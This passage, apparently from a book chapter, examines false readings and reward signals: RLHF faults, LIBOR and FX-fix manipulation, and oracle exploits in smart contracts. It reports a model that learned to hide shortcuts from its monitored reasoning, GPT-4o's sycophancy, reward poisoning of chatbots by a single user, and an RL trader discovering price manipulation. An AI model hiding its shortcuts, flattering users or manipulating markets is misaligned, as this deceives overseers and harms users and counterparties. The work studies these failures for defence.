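Even when raters judge text correctly, the model can receive the wrong reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences, and a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon produced only such text. A reversed reward would normally lead to gibberish, but the model stayed fluent because the same bug reversed the penalty for straying from ordinary text. The researchers were asleep at the time and found the fault only after training had finished.

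Here, one wrong sign in a program inverted every reading, the kind of inversion that made the mirror worlds described earlier seem far-fetched. The raters could see that the text was getting worse, but when they accurately gave it low ratings, the model produced more of it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop the training, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to this reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any production model (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts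 became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

If those signs are a fair count of the shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the fault, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Anthropic found that it had made the same mistake as Google, accidentally training on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced this to several configuration errors.

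In an agent that was not a language model, a recording fault greatly changed the score for the same behaviour. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Fly That Stopped*, studied a scheduler that decides which security tool to run next against a test website. The scheduler received a bonus for trying something new, and the software recognised repeats by the tool's name and the web address. For tools that take no web address as input, the software recorded an empty address and failed to recognise repeats. Two versions of the scheduler each got stuck running a single tool that failed every time. One scored +44.4 because its tool left the address empty and the repeats earned the bonus, while the other scored −8.1 because its tool recorded the address.

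Moutesidis could correct the scores afterwards, but not what the schedulers had learned from them, and had to repeat the whole comparison. In the next comparison, one learning scheduler appeared to do best, but only because it had switched to a tool that often failed and so avoided a penalty for skipped actions that the others still received. When Moutesidis rescored all the schedulers without that penalty, the ranking reversed. The scanner's own speed limiter also returned error messages that looked like website failures, which taught the scheduler to avoid pages that the limiter was protecting. Once the main faults were fixed, the schedulers that learned from rewards did no better on the main outcomes than one that ignored them. Ignoring rewards is a possible defence where fixed rules work well enough, but such a scheduler still depends on correct records of which actions failed.

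### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the shift larger because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

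An invented example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one that still works. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ relative to the main signal, the honest answer leads by

$$(0.8 - 0.6) + w\,(0.5 - 0.9) = 0.2 - 0.4w.$$

Once $w$ passes 0.5, training favours flattery, even if the buttons work correctly. The buttons recorded what users pressed, so by the test in the first section, OpenAI had given too much weight to the wrong quantity. If OpenAI meant the ratings to measure how helpful an answer was, one could also call them false readings of helpfulness.

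Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged the model in this trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the model's training. A model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would do well in such a trial, so the result was weak evidence about whether the ratings were misleading.

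The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone. OpenAI relied on its metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

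OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what the company wants to know, but the data arrive late, like the tent shop's sales, and are harder to trace to a particular answer.

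### Ratings given in bad faith

The users in the GPT-4o case were presumably sincere, but anyone with an account can also rate answers in order to change the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user could carry out this kind of reward poisoning just by sending prompts and rating the answers. After training on those ratings, the model was more likely to repeat the user's false facts to other people. The same method made the code it wrote less secure.

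Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, ask how much harm a limited number of false ratings can do. In each of $K$ rounds, the learner acts once and a person says whether the result is better than a fixed reference. An attacker sees each honest answer before the learner does and can reverse at most $C$ of them in total. The learner cannot get a second rating. It tries to improve the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its outcomes, so $\alpha = 0.1$ covers the worst 10 percent and $\alpha = 1$ covers all of them.

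Ni and Lai's algorithm limits the total regret to the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe the learner's behaviour, and $\kappa$ is small when people's choices depend only weakly on how good the result was. The first term is the loss from having to learn through comparisons at all, and the second is the extra loss from reversed ones.

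A fixed number of false ratings matters less as honest ones accumulate, because the second term does not grow with $K$. But if the attacker can reverse a fixed share of the ratings, such as 1 percent, then $C$ grows with $K$ and the extra loss per round never shrinks. The two terms are equal when $C = \sqrt{\alpha K}$. Over 10,000 rounds, this means about 100 reversed ratings for a learner that counts all outcomes and about 32 for one that counts only the worst tenth. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, but caution about rare bad outcomes clearly makes a learner easier to mislead, because each false rating of such an outcome affects the learner more.

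To limit the effect of false ratings, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar behaviour, where one such rating could move its estimate furthest. It sets the weight before the rating arrives, so the attacker cannot change the weight by reversing that rating. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the algorithm had less regret with the weights than without them. An obscure subject on which a chatbot receives few ratings resembles the little-watched videos in the previous section, where an attack needed only a handful of fake accounts.

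Ni and Lai assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong simplification for a language model. The learner must also know an upper limit on $C$ in advance. A developer might be able to set that limit for paid raters whose work it checks, but it could only guess at one for public users, since an attacker can open more accounts to submit more ratings.

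## Interest-rate benchmarks: how they were manipulated and what duties followed

The banks that supplied figures for the world's most widely used interest rate stood to gain or lose money from the result, as few people who rate a chatbot's answers do. That rate was a benchmark, a published figure used to calculate payments in other people's contracts. For example, a company might borrow at 2 percentage points above the benchmark. When the benchmark is 2.5 percent, the lender's software charges 4.5 percent, and it recalculates the interest every three months without checking whether the benchmark is right. The software doesn't learn, but it is still an agent that acts on a measurement made by someone else.

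The benchmark was LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate. In 2012 it underlay contracts worth well over $300 trillion, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). Many were interest-rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays LIBOR, both on a sum that neither hands over. On a swap of $100 billion, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in LIBOR brings the party that receives it an extra $2.5 million over three months, at the other party's expense. The banks that supplied the figures for LIBOR also traded these swaps.

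### An average of sixteen estimates

Shortly after 11 a.m. in London on every business day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could have borrowed from other banks just before 11. Thomson Reuters, a financial data company, collected the figures, checked them for gross errors, averaged them and published the result for the British Bankers' Association, a trade body. In the measurement chain, the banks did the sensing and interpretation, and Thomson Reuters did the combination and delivery. The manipulation occurred in the banks' submissions and did not require any error in the calculation.

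A bank had usually not borrowed anything at 11 a.m., so an employee known as the submitter had to estimate the rate from earlier loans, prices in related markets and what brokers said. During the financial crisis, submitters often had no comparable loans to go by. A submitter could honestly conclude that the rate lay between 2.50 and 2.53 percent, but had to send in one number, and nobody could easily prove that number wrong.

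For US dollars, the panel had 16 banks until February 2011. Thomson Reuters discarded the highest four figures and the lowest four, then averaged the middle eight. Suppose the honest submissions on some day, in percent, are these:

| Lowest four (discarded) | Middle eight (averaged) | Highest four (discarded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.47, 2.48, 2.48, 2.49 | 2.50, 2.50, 2.51, 2.51, 2.52, 2.52, 2.53, 2.53 | 2.54, 2.55, 2.55, 2.56 |

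The published rate is 2.515 percent. Now one of the banks at 2.50 submits 2.60 instead. That is the highest figure, so Thomson Reuters discards it. But the discarded group has room for only four, so 2.54 drops into the middle eight and takes the place of the missing 2.50. The average rises by

$$\frac{2.54 - 2.50}{8} = 0.005 \text{ percentage points.}$$

For a bank that receives LIBOR on $100 billion for three months, this is worth

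$$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00005 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1{,}250{,}000 \text{ dollars.}$$

Trimming limits what one bank can do. A submission of 2.90 would have had the same effect as 2.60, because either false figure would have been left out of the average. But limiting the effect to 0.005 points gives little protection when the bank can choose how much of its money depends on the rate.

Banks can raise the limit by colluding. The next table shows the effect of more banks joining in and submitting 2.60, starting with those that would have submitted the lowest figures in the middle eight.

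| Banks submitting 2.60 | Published rate | Rise | Gain on $100 billion over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52000 | 0.00500 | $1.25 million |
| 2 | 2.52625 | 0.01125 | $2.81 million |
| 3 | 2.53125 | 0.01625 | $4.06 million |
| 4 | 2.53750 | 0.02250 | $5.63 million |
| 5 | 2.54750 | 0.03250 | $8.13 million |

When up to four banks collude, the average still consists entirely of honest figures, so it can't rise above the highest of them. With a fifth colluder, one false figure enters the average, because only the top four are discarded. If all five submitted 3.60, the published rate would be about 2.67. A median or a majority rule also fails once enough of the readings are false, as the section on measuring the same thing several times explains.

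The gains in a real case could be much smaller. In November 2005, a Deutsche Bank manager in New York told the bank's London submitter that his traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion and would prefer it higher. The submitter had expected to submit 4.29 percent but submitted 4.295 instead. The other seven figures in the middle eight were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063. If the whole $15 billion depended on that day's rate, the bank gained about $7,800, which is trivial for a large bank but took only one email to request.

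### What the traders asked for

In June 2012, the UK's financial regulator fined Barclays over its interest-rate benchmark submissions. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) records at least 257 requests from the bank's derivatives traders to its submitters between January 2005 and June 2009, of which 173 concerned dollar LIBOR. At least 14 traders made these requests. One trader set calendar reminders to ask for a low or a high rate, and at least one shouted across the trading floor to check that no colleague wanted the opposite.

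The traders understood how the trimming worked. On 10 March 2006, one asked for a three-month figure so low that Barclays would "get kicked out" of the average. He said the desk had about 80 billion depending on the following Monday's rate. If that was in dollars, each change of 0.01 percentage points in the rate was worth $2 million. That Monday, the submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 percent instead of 4.91. If Barclays' figure stayed among the middle eight, this lowered LIBOR by an eighth of 0.01 percentage points and was worth about $250,000.

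The regulator also compared each submission with the previous day's figure and with other banks' figures to check whether it had followed the request. For dollar LIBOR, the submission was consistent with about 70 percent of 111 requests and inconsistent with 14 percent. Some submissions would have moved in the requested direction anyway, so the 70 percent figure probably overstates the traders' influence. The messages are better evidence. In December 2006, for example, a submitter was asked for a low rate on the coming Monday and set himself a reminder, and on that one day Barclays' figure dropped by 0.005 points.

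Barclays' traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks. Most concerned EURIBOR, the equivalent benchmark for the euro, which had a panel of at least 40 banks and averaged the submissions left after discarding the highest and lowest 15 percent. With 40 banks, that left 28 figures, so a single bank had much less effect than on a panel of 16, which may be why the traders asked other banks for help. Some also encouraged colleagues who dealt in cash to bid at particular rates in the money markets, where submitters at other banks would see the bids and might take them into account. An honest submitter could then report a distorted rate, and comparing banks' submissions would not have revealed the distortion as one bank's error.

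A different motive appeared during the financial crisis, when journalists read a high public submission as a sign that the bank was struggling to borrow. Between September 2007 and May 2009, Barclays' managers told submitters to lower their figures to avoid bad press, a practice known as lowballing. Barclays believed that other banks were doing the same, and its own figures remained relatively high. Publishing individual submissions let outsiders compare them, but it also gave every bank a reason to understate its own. From July 2013, the administrator waited three months before publishing individual submissions.

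Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and its compliance staff failed to deal properly with concerns that colleagues raised on three occasions in 2007 and 2008. Outside supervision was also weak. Submitting figures to LIBOR and administering it were not regulated activities at the time. The Financial Services Authority later reviewed its own conduct and concluded that it had looked at the information about LIBOR too narrowly because these activities were unregulated and it was focused on the financial crisis. It also concluded that it should have considered the likelihood of lowballing.

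The regulator could still punish Barclays under general rules that require firms to observe proper standards of market conduct, control their risks and take due care. The fine was £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because Barclays settled early. The Financial Services Authority's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* also reports US penalties of $200 million from the derivatives regulator and $160 million from the Department of Justice.

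### Real trades at 4 p.m.

Traders also manipulated a benchmark based on real trades, even though nobody could submit a false estimate to it. Investment funds that own foreign shares need one exchange rate a day to value them, and most use the rate that the data service WM/Reuters publishes for 4 p.m. in London. For major currencies, WM/Reuters used to calculate this rate, known as the fix, from trades and offers in the one minute around 4 p.m.

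Funds often ask a bank to exchange currency at the fix, whatever it turns out to be. Suppose a bank has promised to sell its clients €500 million at the fix, and the price shortly before 4 p.m. is $1.3000 per euro. The bank buys €300 million at that price. It then buys the other €200 million in a burst during the one-minute window, which pushes the fix up to $1.3010. If it pays the fix for the €200 million, it breaks even on them and makes $300,000 on the first €300 million, at its clients' expense.

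The bank takes a risk, because a rival with large orders to sell could push the price down in the same minute. To reduce this risk, traders at competing banks told one another about their clients' orders in private chat rooms, and sometimes passed orders to whichever bank was best placed to move the rate. In November 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority, which by then regulated market conduct in the UK, fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control such practices. The US derivatives regulator fined the same five banks more than $1.4 billion. In May 2015, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros.

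These trades don't quite match the usual idea of tampering, because the fix correctly recorded prices that people had paid. The traders changed the price being measured, but only for a minute, and their clients wanted a fair price for the day. A second record of the same trades or proof of their origin would not have helped. In February 2015, WM/Reuters lengthened the window to five minutes, so anyone trying to move the rate has to hold the price for longer and trade against more people.

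### Administrators, contributors and users

In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They make the administrator responsible for the whole process, including any part it outsources. The administrator should manage conflicts of interest, publish its method, keep records for five years and have a plan for ending the benchmark. The benchmark should rest on real transactions in an active market where possible. Expert judgement is acceptable, but the administrator should explain how far each figure relied on it. Regulators have pressed administrators to follow the principles, although they are not law.

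The EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since January 2018, places duties on a benchmark's administrator, contributors and users. The administrator must be authorised or registered, check the data it receives, give contributors a code of conduct and report suspected manipulation to the authorities. A regulated firm that contributes data must control who submits it, manage conflicts of interest and consider whether the way it pays staff gives them a reason to manipulate the figure. A bank, insurer or fund manager that uses a benchmark may generally choose only one whose administrator meets the legal requirements, and must keep a written plan in case the benchmark changes greatly or disappears.

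The duties on users are the least obvious. In the LIBOR cases, regulators pursued the banks that supplied false figures, and a lender that only copied the published rate into its contracts had done nothing wrong. The regulation still requires such a lender (a deployer, in the terms used for agents) to look into where the rate comes from and prepare for it to be discontinued.

Since 1 January 2026, the regulation has applied mainly to benchmarks classed as critical or significant, along with certain climate and commodity benchmarks. A benchmark normally counts as significant if financial products worth at least €50 billion use it. The change removes a lot of paperwork for thousands of minor indices. It also leaves out some benchmarks with few inputs and little trading behind them. These may be cheaper to manipulate, though the rewards should also be smaller.

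### What replaced LIBOR

Better rules for submitters could not fix the shortage of loans on which to base their figures. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority, said in a July 2017 speech that around a dozen banks had been submitting figures every day for one combination of currency and loan period, though together they had made just 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. He announced that the authority would not compel banks to submit after 2021.

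Most LIBOR panels closed at the end of 2021, and the remaining US dollar panels closed on 30 June 2023. EURIBOR is still published, with a method that relies much more on transactions. The main replacement for dollar contracts is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from more than $1 trillion of actual overnight loans each day. Moving it requires borrowing or lending very large sums at bad prices. The currency fix shows that this can still be profitable if the manipulator has enough at stake, but it costs far more than emailing a submitter.

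SOFR also measures something different. LIBOR covered unsecured loans for up to a year, so it rose when banks looked likely to fail. SOFR covers overnight loans secured by US government bonds, so it reflects almost none of that risk. A bank that lends at SOFR plus a fixed margin may see its own borrowing costs rise in a crisis while its income does not. The reform therefore made the benchmark more reliable partly by choosing a quantity that is easier to measure.

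This difference mattered for old contracts that still referred to LIBOR. Under many of them, if LIBOR was unavailable, the parties were to ask several banks for quotes and, if that failed, use the last published rate. The drafters were planning for an interruption of a few days. Once LIBOR ended permanently, using the last published rate would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one for the rest of the contract.

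The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body for derivatives, wrote replacement terms that thousands of firms adopted. The terms replace LIBOR with SOFR, compounded over the interest period, plus a fixed amount equal to the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, that amount is 0.26161 percentage points. If SOFR comes to 4 percent over three months, a contract that used to pay LIBOR plus 2 percentage points now pays about 6.26 percent. A US law of March 2022 supplied a similar replacement for contracts that lacked workable replacement terms. The fixed amount preserves the median gap but can't reproduce the way LIBOR rose in a banking crisis, so one party to each contract has lost some protection.

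### The convictions and the meaning of a false submission

Between 2013 and 2019, the UK's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people for trying to manipulate LIBOR or EURIBOR. Two pleaded guilty, and juries convicted seven and acquitted 11. Tom Hayes, who traded derivatives linked to yen LIBOR at UBS and Citigroup, received 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, received four years over EURIBOR. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both men's convictions.

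Hayes admitted asking for high or low submissions, but said he wanted submitters only to choose among legitimate rates. If a submitter thought 1.23 and 1.24 percent equally justified, and Hayes wanted a low rate, he wanted the submitter to choose 1.23. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission was not genuine if the submitter had taken any account of a trading advantage, even if the submitter would have chosen the same figure anyway. Because Hayes admitted asking for such submissions, the direction settled that he had agreed to procure false ones. The jury had little left to decide except whether he had been dishonest.

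The Supreme Court held that a submission expresses an opinion and is false if the submitter does not hold that opinion. Whether the submitter held it is a question of fact for the jury. A jury might infer from a trader's request that the figure was not the submitter's real estimate, but a judge can't order the jury to do so. The directions in Palombo's trial were less seriously flawed but contained the same basic error. They also gave the impression that taking commercial interests into account was itself a crime, when at most it broke the bank's contract with the bodies that ran EURIBOR.

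A US appeal court had used another test in 2022, when it reversed the convictions of the Deutsche Bank manager who sent the 2005 email and of a colleague. Under that test, whatever the motive, a submission is false only if the bank could not have borrowed at the stated rate. The UK court pointed out that an inflated submission could never be false under this test, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend at more than the market rate.

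The three tests give different answers for the Barclays submitter who wrote that he would submit 4.90 although he should be posting 4.91. Under the trial judge's direction, the figure was false because he had considered the traders' interests. Under the American test, it was probably not false, because the bank may well have been able to borrow at 4.90. One Barclays submitter told investigators that he had moved his figures by one or two hundredths of a percentage point on request, but thought the bank could still have raised money at those rates. Under the UK Supreme Court's test, the answer depends on what the submitter believed, and the message is strong evidence that he did not believe 4.90 was right.

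The Supreme Court said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either Hayes or Palombo, and it did not find either man innocent. It accepted that LIBOR's definition did not allow a bank to consider commercial advantage, including the benefit to its own trades, when making submissions. It objected only to treating a breach of the definition as proof of a lie. The ruling did not affect the fines that banks had agreed to pay.

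The Serious Fraud Office ruled out a retrial of Hayes and Palombo as not in the public interest (*Response to Supreme Court judgment*, 2025), so no jury will decide the remaining question about them. On 7 October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders and submitters (Criminal Cases Review Commission, *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed*, 2026). The prosecutors did not oppose those appeals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Two days later, the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty but argued that he had done so on the wrong legal basis. The judges said they would give their reasons later (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026).

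That left one of the nine convictions standing, that of Peter Johnson of Barclays, who had also pleaded guilty. The Serious Fraud Office considered it safe in August 2025, before Bittar's appeal succeeded.

All these prosecutions relied on conspiracy to defraud, an old and loosely defined offence, because the UK had no specific law against manipulating a benchmark at the time. The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark, and prosecutors no longer have to prove an agreement with anyone else. The same part of the Act covers conduct, including some trades, that creates a false impression of a price. But a prosecutor who relies on a submitter's statement must still show that it was false, so the Supreme Court's reasoning about opinions is likely to matter under the new law too.

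### From traders to automated agents

A trading program could learn to manipulate prices as the currency traders did, even if no one told it to. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated market where trades move the price, without giving it a model of how the market works. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable ways to manipulate them, even from quite limited training data. The simulation is far simpler than a real currency market and has no regulator, but the agent needed only a score based on profit and the ability to influence the price that determined its profit. Many trading programs have both.

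A learned trading policy that manipulated a benchmark would be harder to catch by the methods that worked on LIBOR. Investigators relied heavily on messages in which people asked for false figures and thanked one another for them. A learned policy leaves a record of its trades but no messages explaining them. The UK Supreme Court's test also depends on what a person believed, so it is little help when software produces the submission. A court could more easily ask whether the software followed the published method and what the people who ran it knew.

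An agent that averages 16 graders or sensors after dropping the top and bottom four readings faces the same limits as LIBOR's trimmed average, whether the false readings come from colluding banks or from faulty models built on the same data. The comparison between the cost of moving a reading and the money that depends on it also applies to agents. Clicks, like LIBOR submissions, cost almost nothing to falsify, while a count of completed purchases is closer to SOFR. A deployer can also borrow the idea of a fallback by deciding in advance what the agent should do when a feed stops.

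Most of these legal duties do not apply to the measurements used to train AI systems. The EU regulation covers figures used in financial products and investment funds, so it does not apply to suppliers of reward models or companies that count video views. A false LIBOR figure affected only the contracts that used that day's rate, whereas a learning agent can carry an error forward into its later behavior. The two parties to a LIBOR contract also had opposite interests, so each false figure harmed someone who had a reason to complain. The manipulation was still slow to come to light, because a loss of a few thousandths of a point looks like ordinary market movement, but regulators and courts could identify the people they needed to protect. When a recommender or chatbot is trained on a false reading, the people affected may never learn that the reading existed.

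## Price feeds and weather stations that settle contracts automatically

An automated contract, or smart contract, is a program that holds money and pays it out by rules its developers wrote in advance. It can move money within seconds of receiving a number, and often nobody can reverse the payment. Interest on a loan tied to LIBOR, by contrast, was recalculated every three months, which left time to find a mistake and repay it. A smart contract runs on a blockchain, a shared record of which many computers keep identical copies, and it can read only what that record contains. If its rules refer to the price of bitcoin or the temperature in Paris, an outside source such as a price feed has to add the number to the record.

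The programs that settle these contracts follow fixed rules and do not learn, so the harm from a false reading comes from what they do before the next correct reading arrives.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 tokens worth $100 each in a lending contract and borrows $700 against them. The contract allows a debt of up to 80 percent of the deposit's value, so the loan is safe while the token's price stays above $87.50. Below that price, the contract lets outsiders repay the debt and take the deposit, which is called liquidation. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* describes this step in the contracts of Vesu, a lender on the blockchain Starknet. The outsider also collects a fee, and if the deposit no longer covers the debt, the lenders share the loss.

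This borrower would lose a deposit that adequately backed the loan if the feed reported a false price of $50. A false price of $5,000 would let the borrower take out $40,000 against tokens worth $1,000 and never repay the lenders.

### From a market to a payment

The source of a price is usually an exchange where people trade the token. The feed's operator collects prices from several exchanges, combines them into one figure and signs it so that others can check who issued it, as the section on proving where a measurement came from explains. A program on the blockchain, the verifier, checks the signature, and the contract then acts on the figure. Signature and verification are both part of delivery in the measurement chain described earlier.

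Incidents from 2026 show that automatic settlement can fail at different points. In nearly all of them, the last step worked, and the contract paid out according to its rules.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket, a blockchain betting site, lets customers bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris. It reportedly settled these bets using a single sensor that the French weather service, Météo-France, runs near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April and passed 22°C, while other sources gave different readings. The true temperature was probably about 18°C. KEYT reported that the sensor reached 22°C again on 15 April, four degrees higher than the day before.

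Bets on the two evenings paid out about $34,000, including $20,000 to one user on 15 April. DL News found that a few new accounts won heavily on those days. Total betting on each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Infoclimat, a weather association, noticed both spikes and alerted Météo-France. Technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. Météo-France told DL News that the complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". According to an unverified rumour, someone had used a hair dryer.

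Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) described a police investigation that had not yet confirmed tampering in late April. By August, Polymarket was contesting a ban in France, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026). Critics in several countries accuse the site of giving people an incentive to trade on inside information, or even start fires, to win bets.

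The bet was easy to win because it depended on the daily maximum, which a few minutes of warm air can set. If the full 4°C rise had lasted for twelve minutes, it would have raised the 24-hour average by only about 0.03°C, which would have made almost no difference to a heating controller scored on daily averages. A filter for sudden jumps might not have helped. The American stations described earlier reject a value that differs from the last one by more than 10°F, but this whole rise was about 7°F.

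### A thin market and a wrong price

A token's price can be just as easy to move if few people trade it, and a feed that includes a price from such a market can pass a wrong price to every contract that uses it. Suppose four busy exchanges price a token at $1.00 and a fifth, where one buyer has just overpaid, prices it at $3.00. The average is $1.40, and every borrower can take out 40 percent more. A median would have stayed at $1.00, for the reason given in the section on measuring the same thing several times.

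On 24 March 2025, a feed error raised the reported price of a token accepted as a deposit by Nostra, another lender on Starknet, from $0.1793 to $0.5897, according to a statement quoted by The Blockchain (2025). Nostra switched off borrowing and told users to withdraw the affected tokens. It had no second feed to check their prices against, which it said made the risk hard to manage.

Sometimes the whole market is thin, and no better price exists to blend in. Rekt's *Yieldblox* describes a case from February 2026 involving a token backed by US government bonds, which should have traded at about $1.06. The market that priced it had less than a dollar of trading an hour and fewer than five tokens on sale. Afterwards the feed's operator maintained that it had quoted the market correctly, while the lender said that somebody had manipulated the price. Both could be true. (The trader in the Mango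 Markets case, which the section on who answers for false readings covers, also moved a price by buying.)

The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million* reports that in August 2026, trades in another thin market set off $36.1 million of liquidations in about 14 minutes. Pendle splits an investment into two tokens, one for the principal and one for the yield, so when the yield token's price rises, the principal token's price falls. A single account bought yield tokens in a $9 million pool and pushed the principal token down by 2.8 percent. This drop triggered the liquidations because people had borrowed $52 million against principal tokens, and many had used the loans to buy more of them. The lenders lost nothing. Pendle and the firm managing the lenders' money both said that the feed had worked as designed. By the test in the first section, the problem was a wrong quantity rather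 than a false reading, since the deployers had chosen to value a large lending market by the last trades in a small pool.

The Vesu incident is a clearer case of a false reading. On 4 September 2026, Vesu's price provider, Pragma, briefly sent incorrect prices. Outsiders liquidated 47 loans, affecting about $3 million in deposits, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). Vesu reported the incident by the next day and said that its own contracts had worked as intended. It was working with Pragma, two organisations behind Starknet and the managers of the lending pools to recover the borrowers' money.

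Vesu's design included several safeguards. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, describes prices that are the median of several sources and come with the number of contributing providers and the age of the data. ChainSecurity lists settings for the maximum age of a price, the number of sources and a time window. The wrong prices still passed these checks. Either the affected pools had loose settings or the error arose somewhere the checks could not detect it. For instance, taking the median of several exchanges does not help if the provider makes a mistake afterwards.

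### False reports that the contracts accepted

In the next two failures, the attackers did not need to move market prices. Ostium is an exchange where people bet on price movements with borrowed money, and a vault funded by outside investors pays the winners. On 15 July 2026, an attacker drained 23.75 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, from that vault. According to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit*, Ostium said someone had gained access to its systems outside the blockchain and used them to submit fraudulent bitcoin prices.

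DeFiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* reconstructs the trades from the public record. The attacker bought bitcoin at a reported price of $5,000 and sold near the true price of about $60,000. The price difference alone multiplied the stake by 12, and borrowing multiplied it much further, turning a deposit of about $1,000 into $11.86 million. Anyone could see the false prices in the record, but the operator had to investigate to find out how the attacker had been able to deliver them.

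The false reports carried a signature that the contract was set to accept, according to a technical trace cited in Rekt's *Ostium*. The verifier therefore accepted them, although any check on the price itself should have caught a value one-twelfth of the true one. The founder said the attack lasted from 14:18 to 14:23 UTC and that the team noticed within minutes and coordinated a pause within the hour. Whale Alert's *Ostium says off-chain infrastructure breach enabled $23.75M USDC exploit* (2026) adds that automated monitoring limited the losses and that trading resumed on 23 July. Traders kept their deposits, but investors in the vault bore the loss and were still waiting for a promised recovery plan at the end of July.

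Five days before the Ostium attack, someone robbed Bonzo Lend, a lender on the Hedera network, by getting its verifier to accept a report that no legitimate signer had approved. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) describes Bonzo's preliminary incident report, which gives the sequence of events on the evening of 10 July, New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
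| 8:40 p.m. | The attacker deposits 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars |
| 8:51 p.m. | The verifier accepts a price about a trillion times too high, and within seconds the attacker borrows about $9.05 million |
| 9:36 p.m. | A legitimate update restores the price |
| 9:41 p.m. | Bonzo pauses lending |

A second account borrowed about $1 million while the false price was in effect, and its owner then contacted Bonzo and said they would return the money. Nothing in the contract would have stopped the owner from keeping it, because the false price was available to everyone for 45 minutes. The first public warning came from an independent investigator who noticed large sums leaving Hedera.

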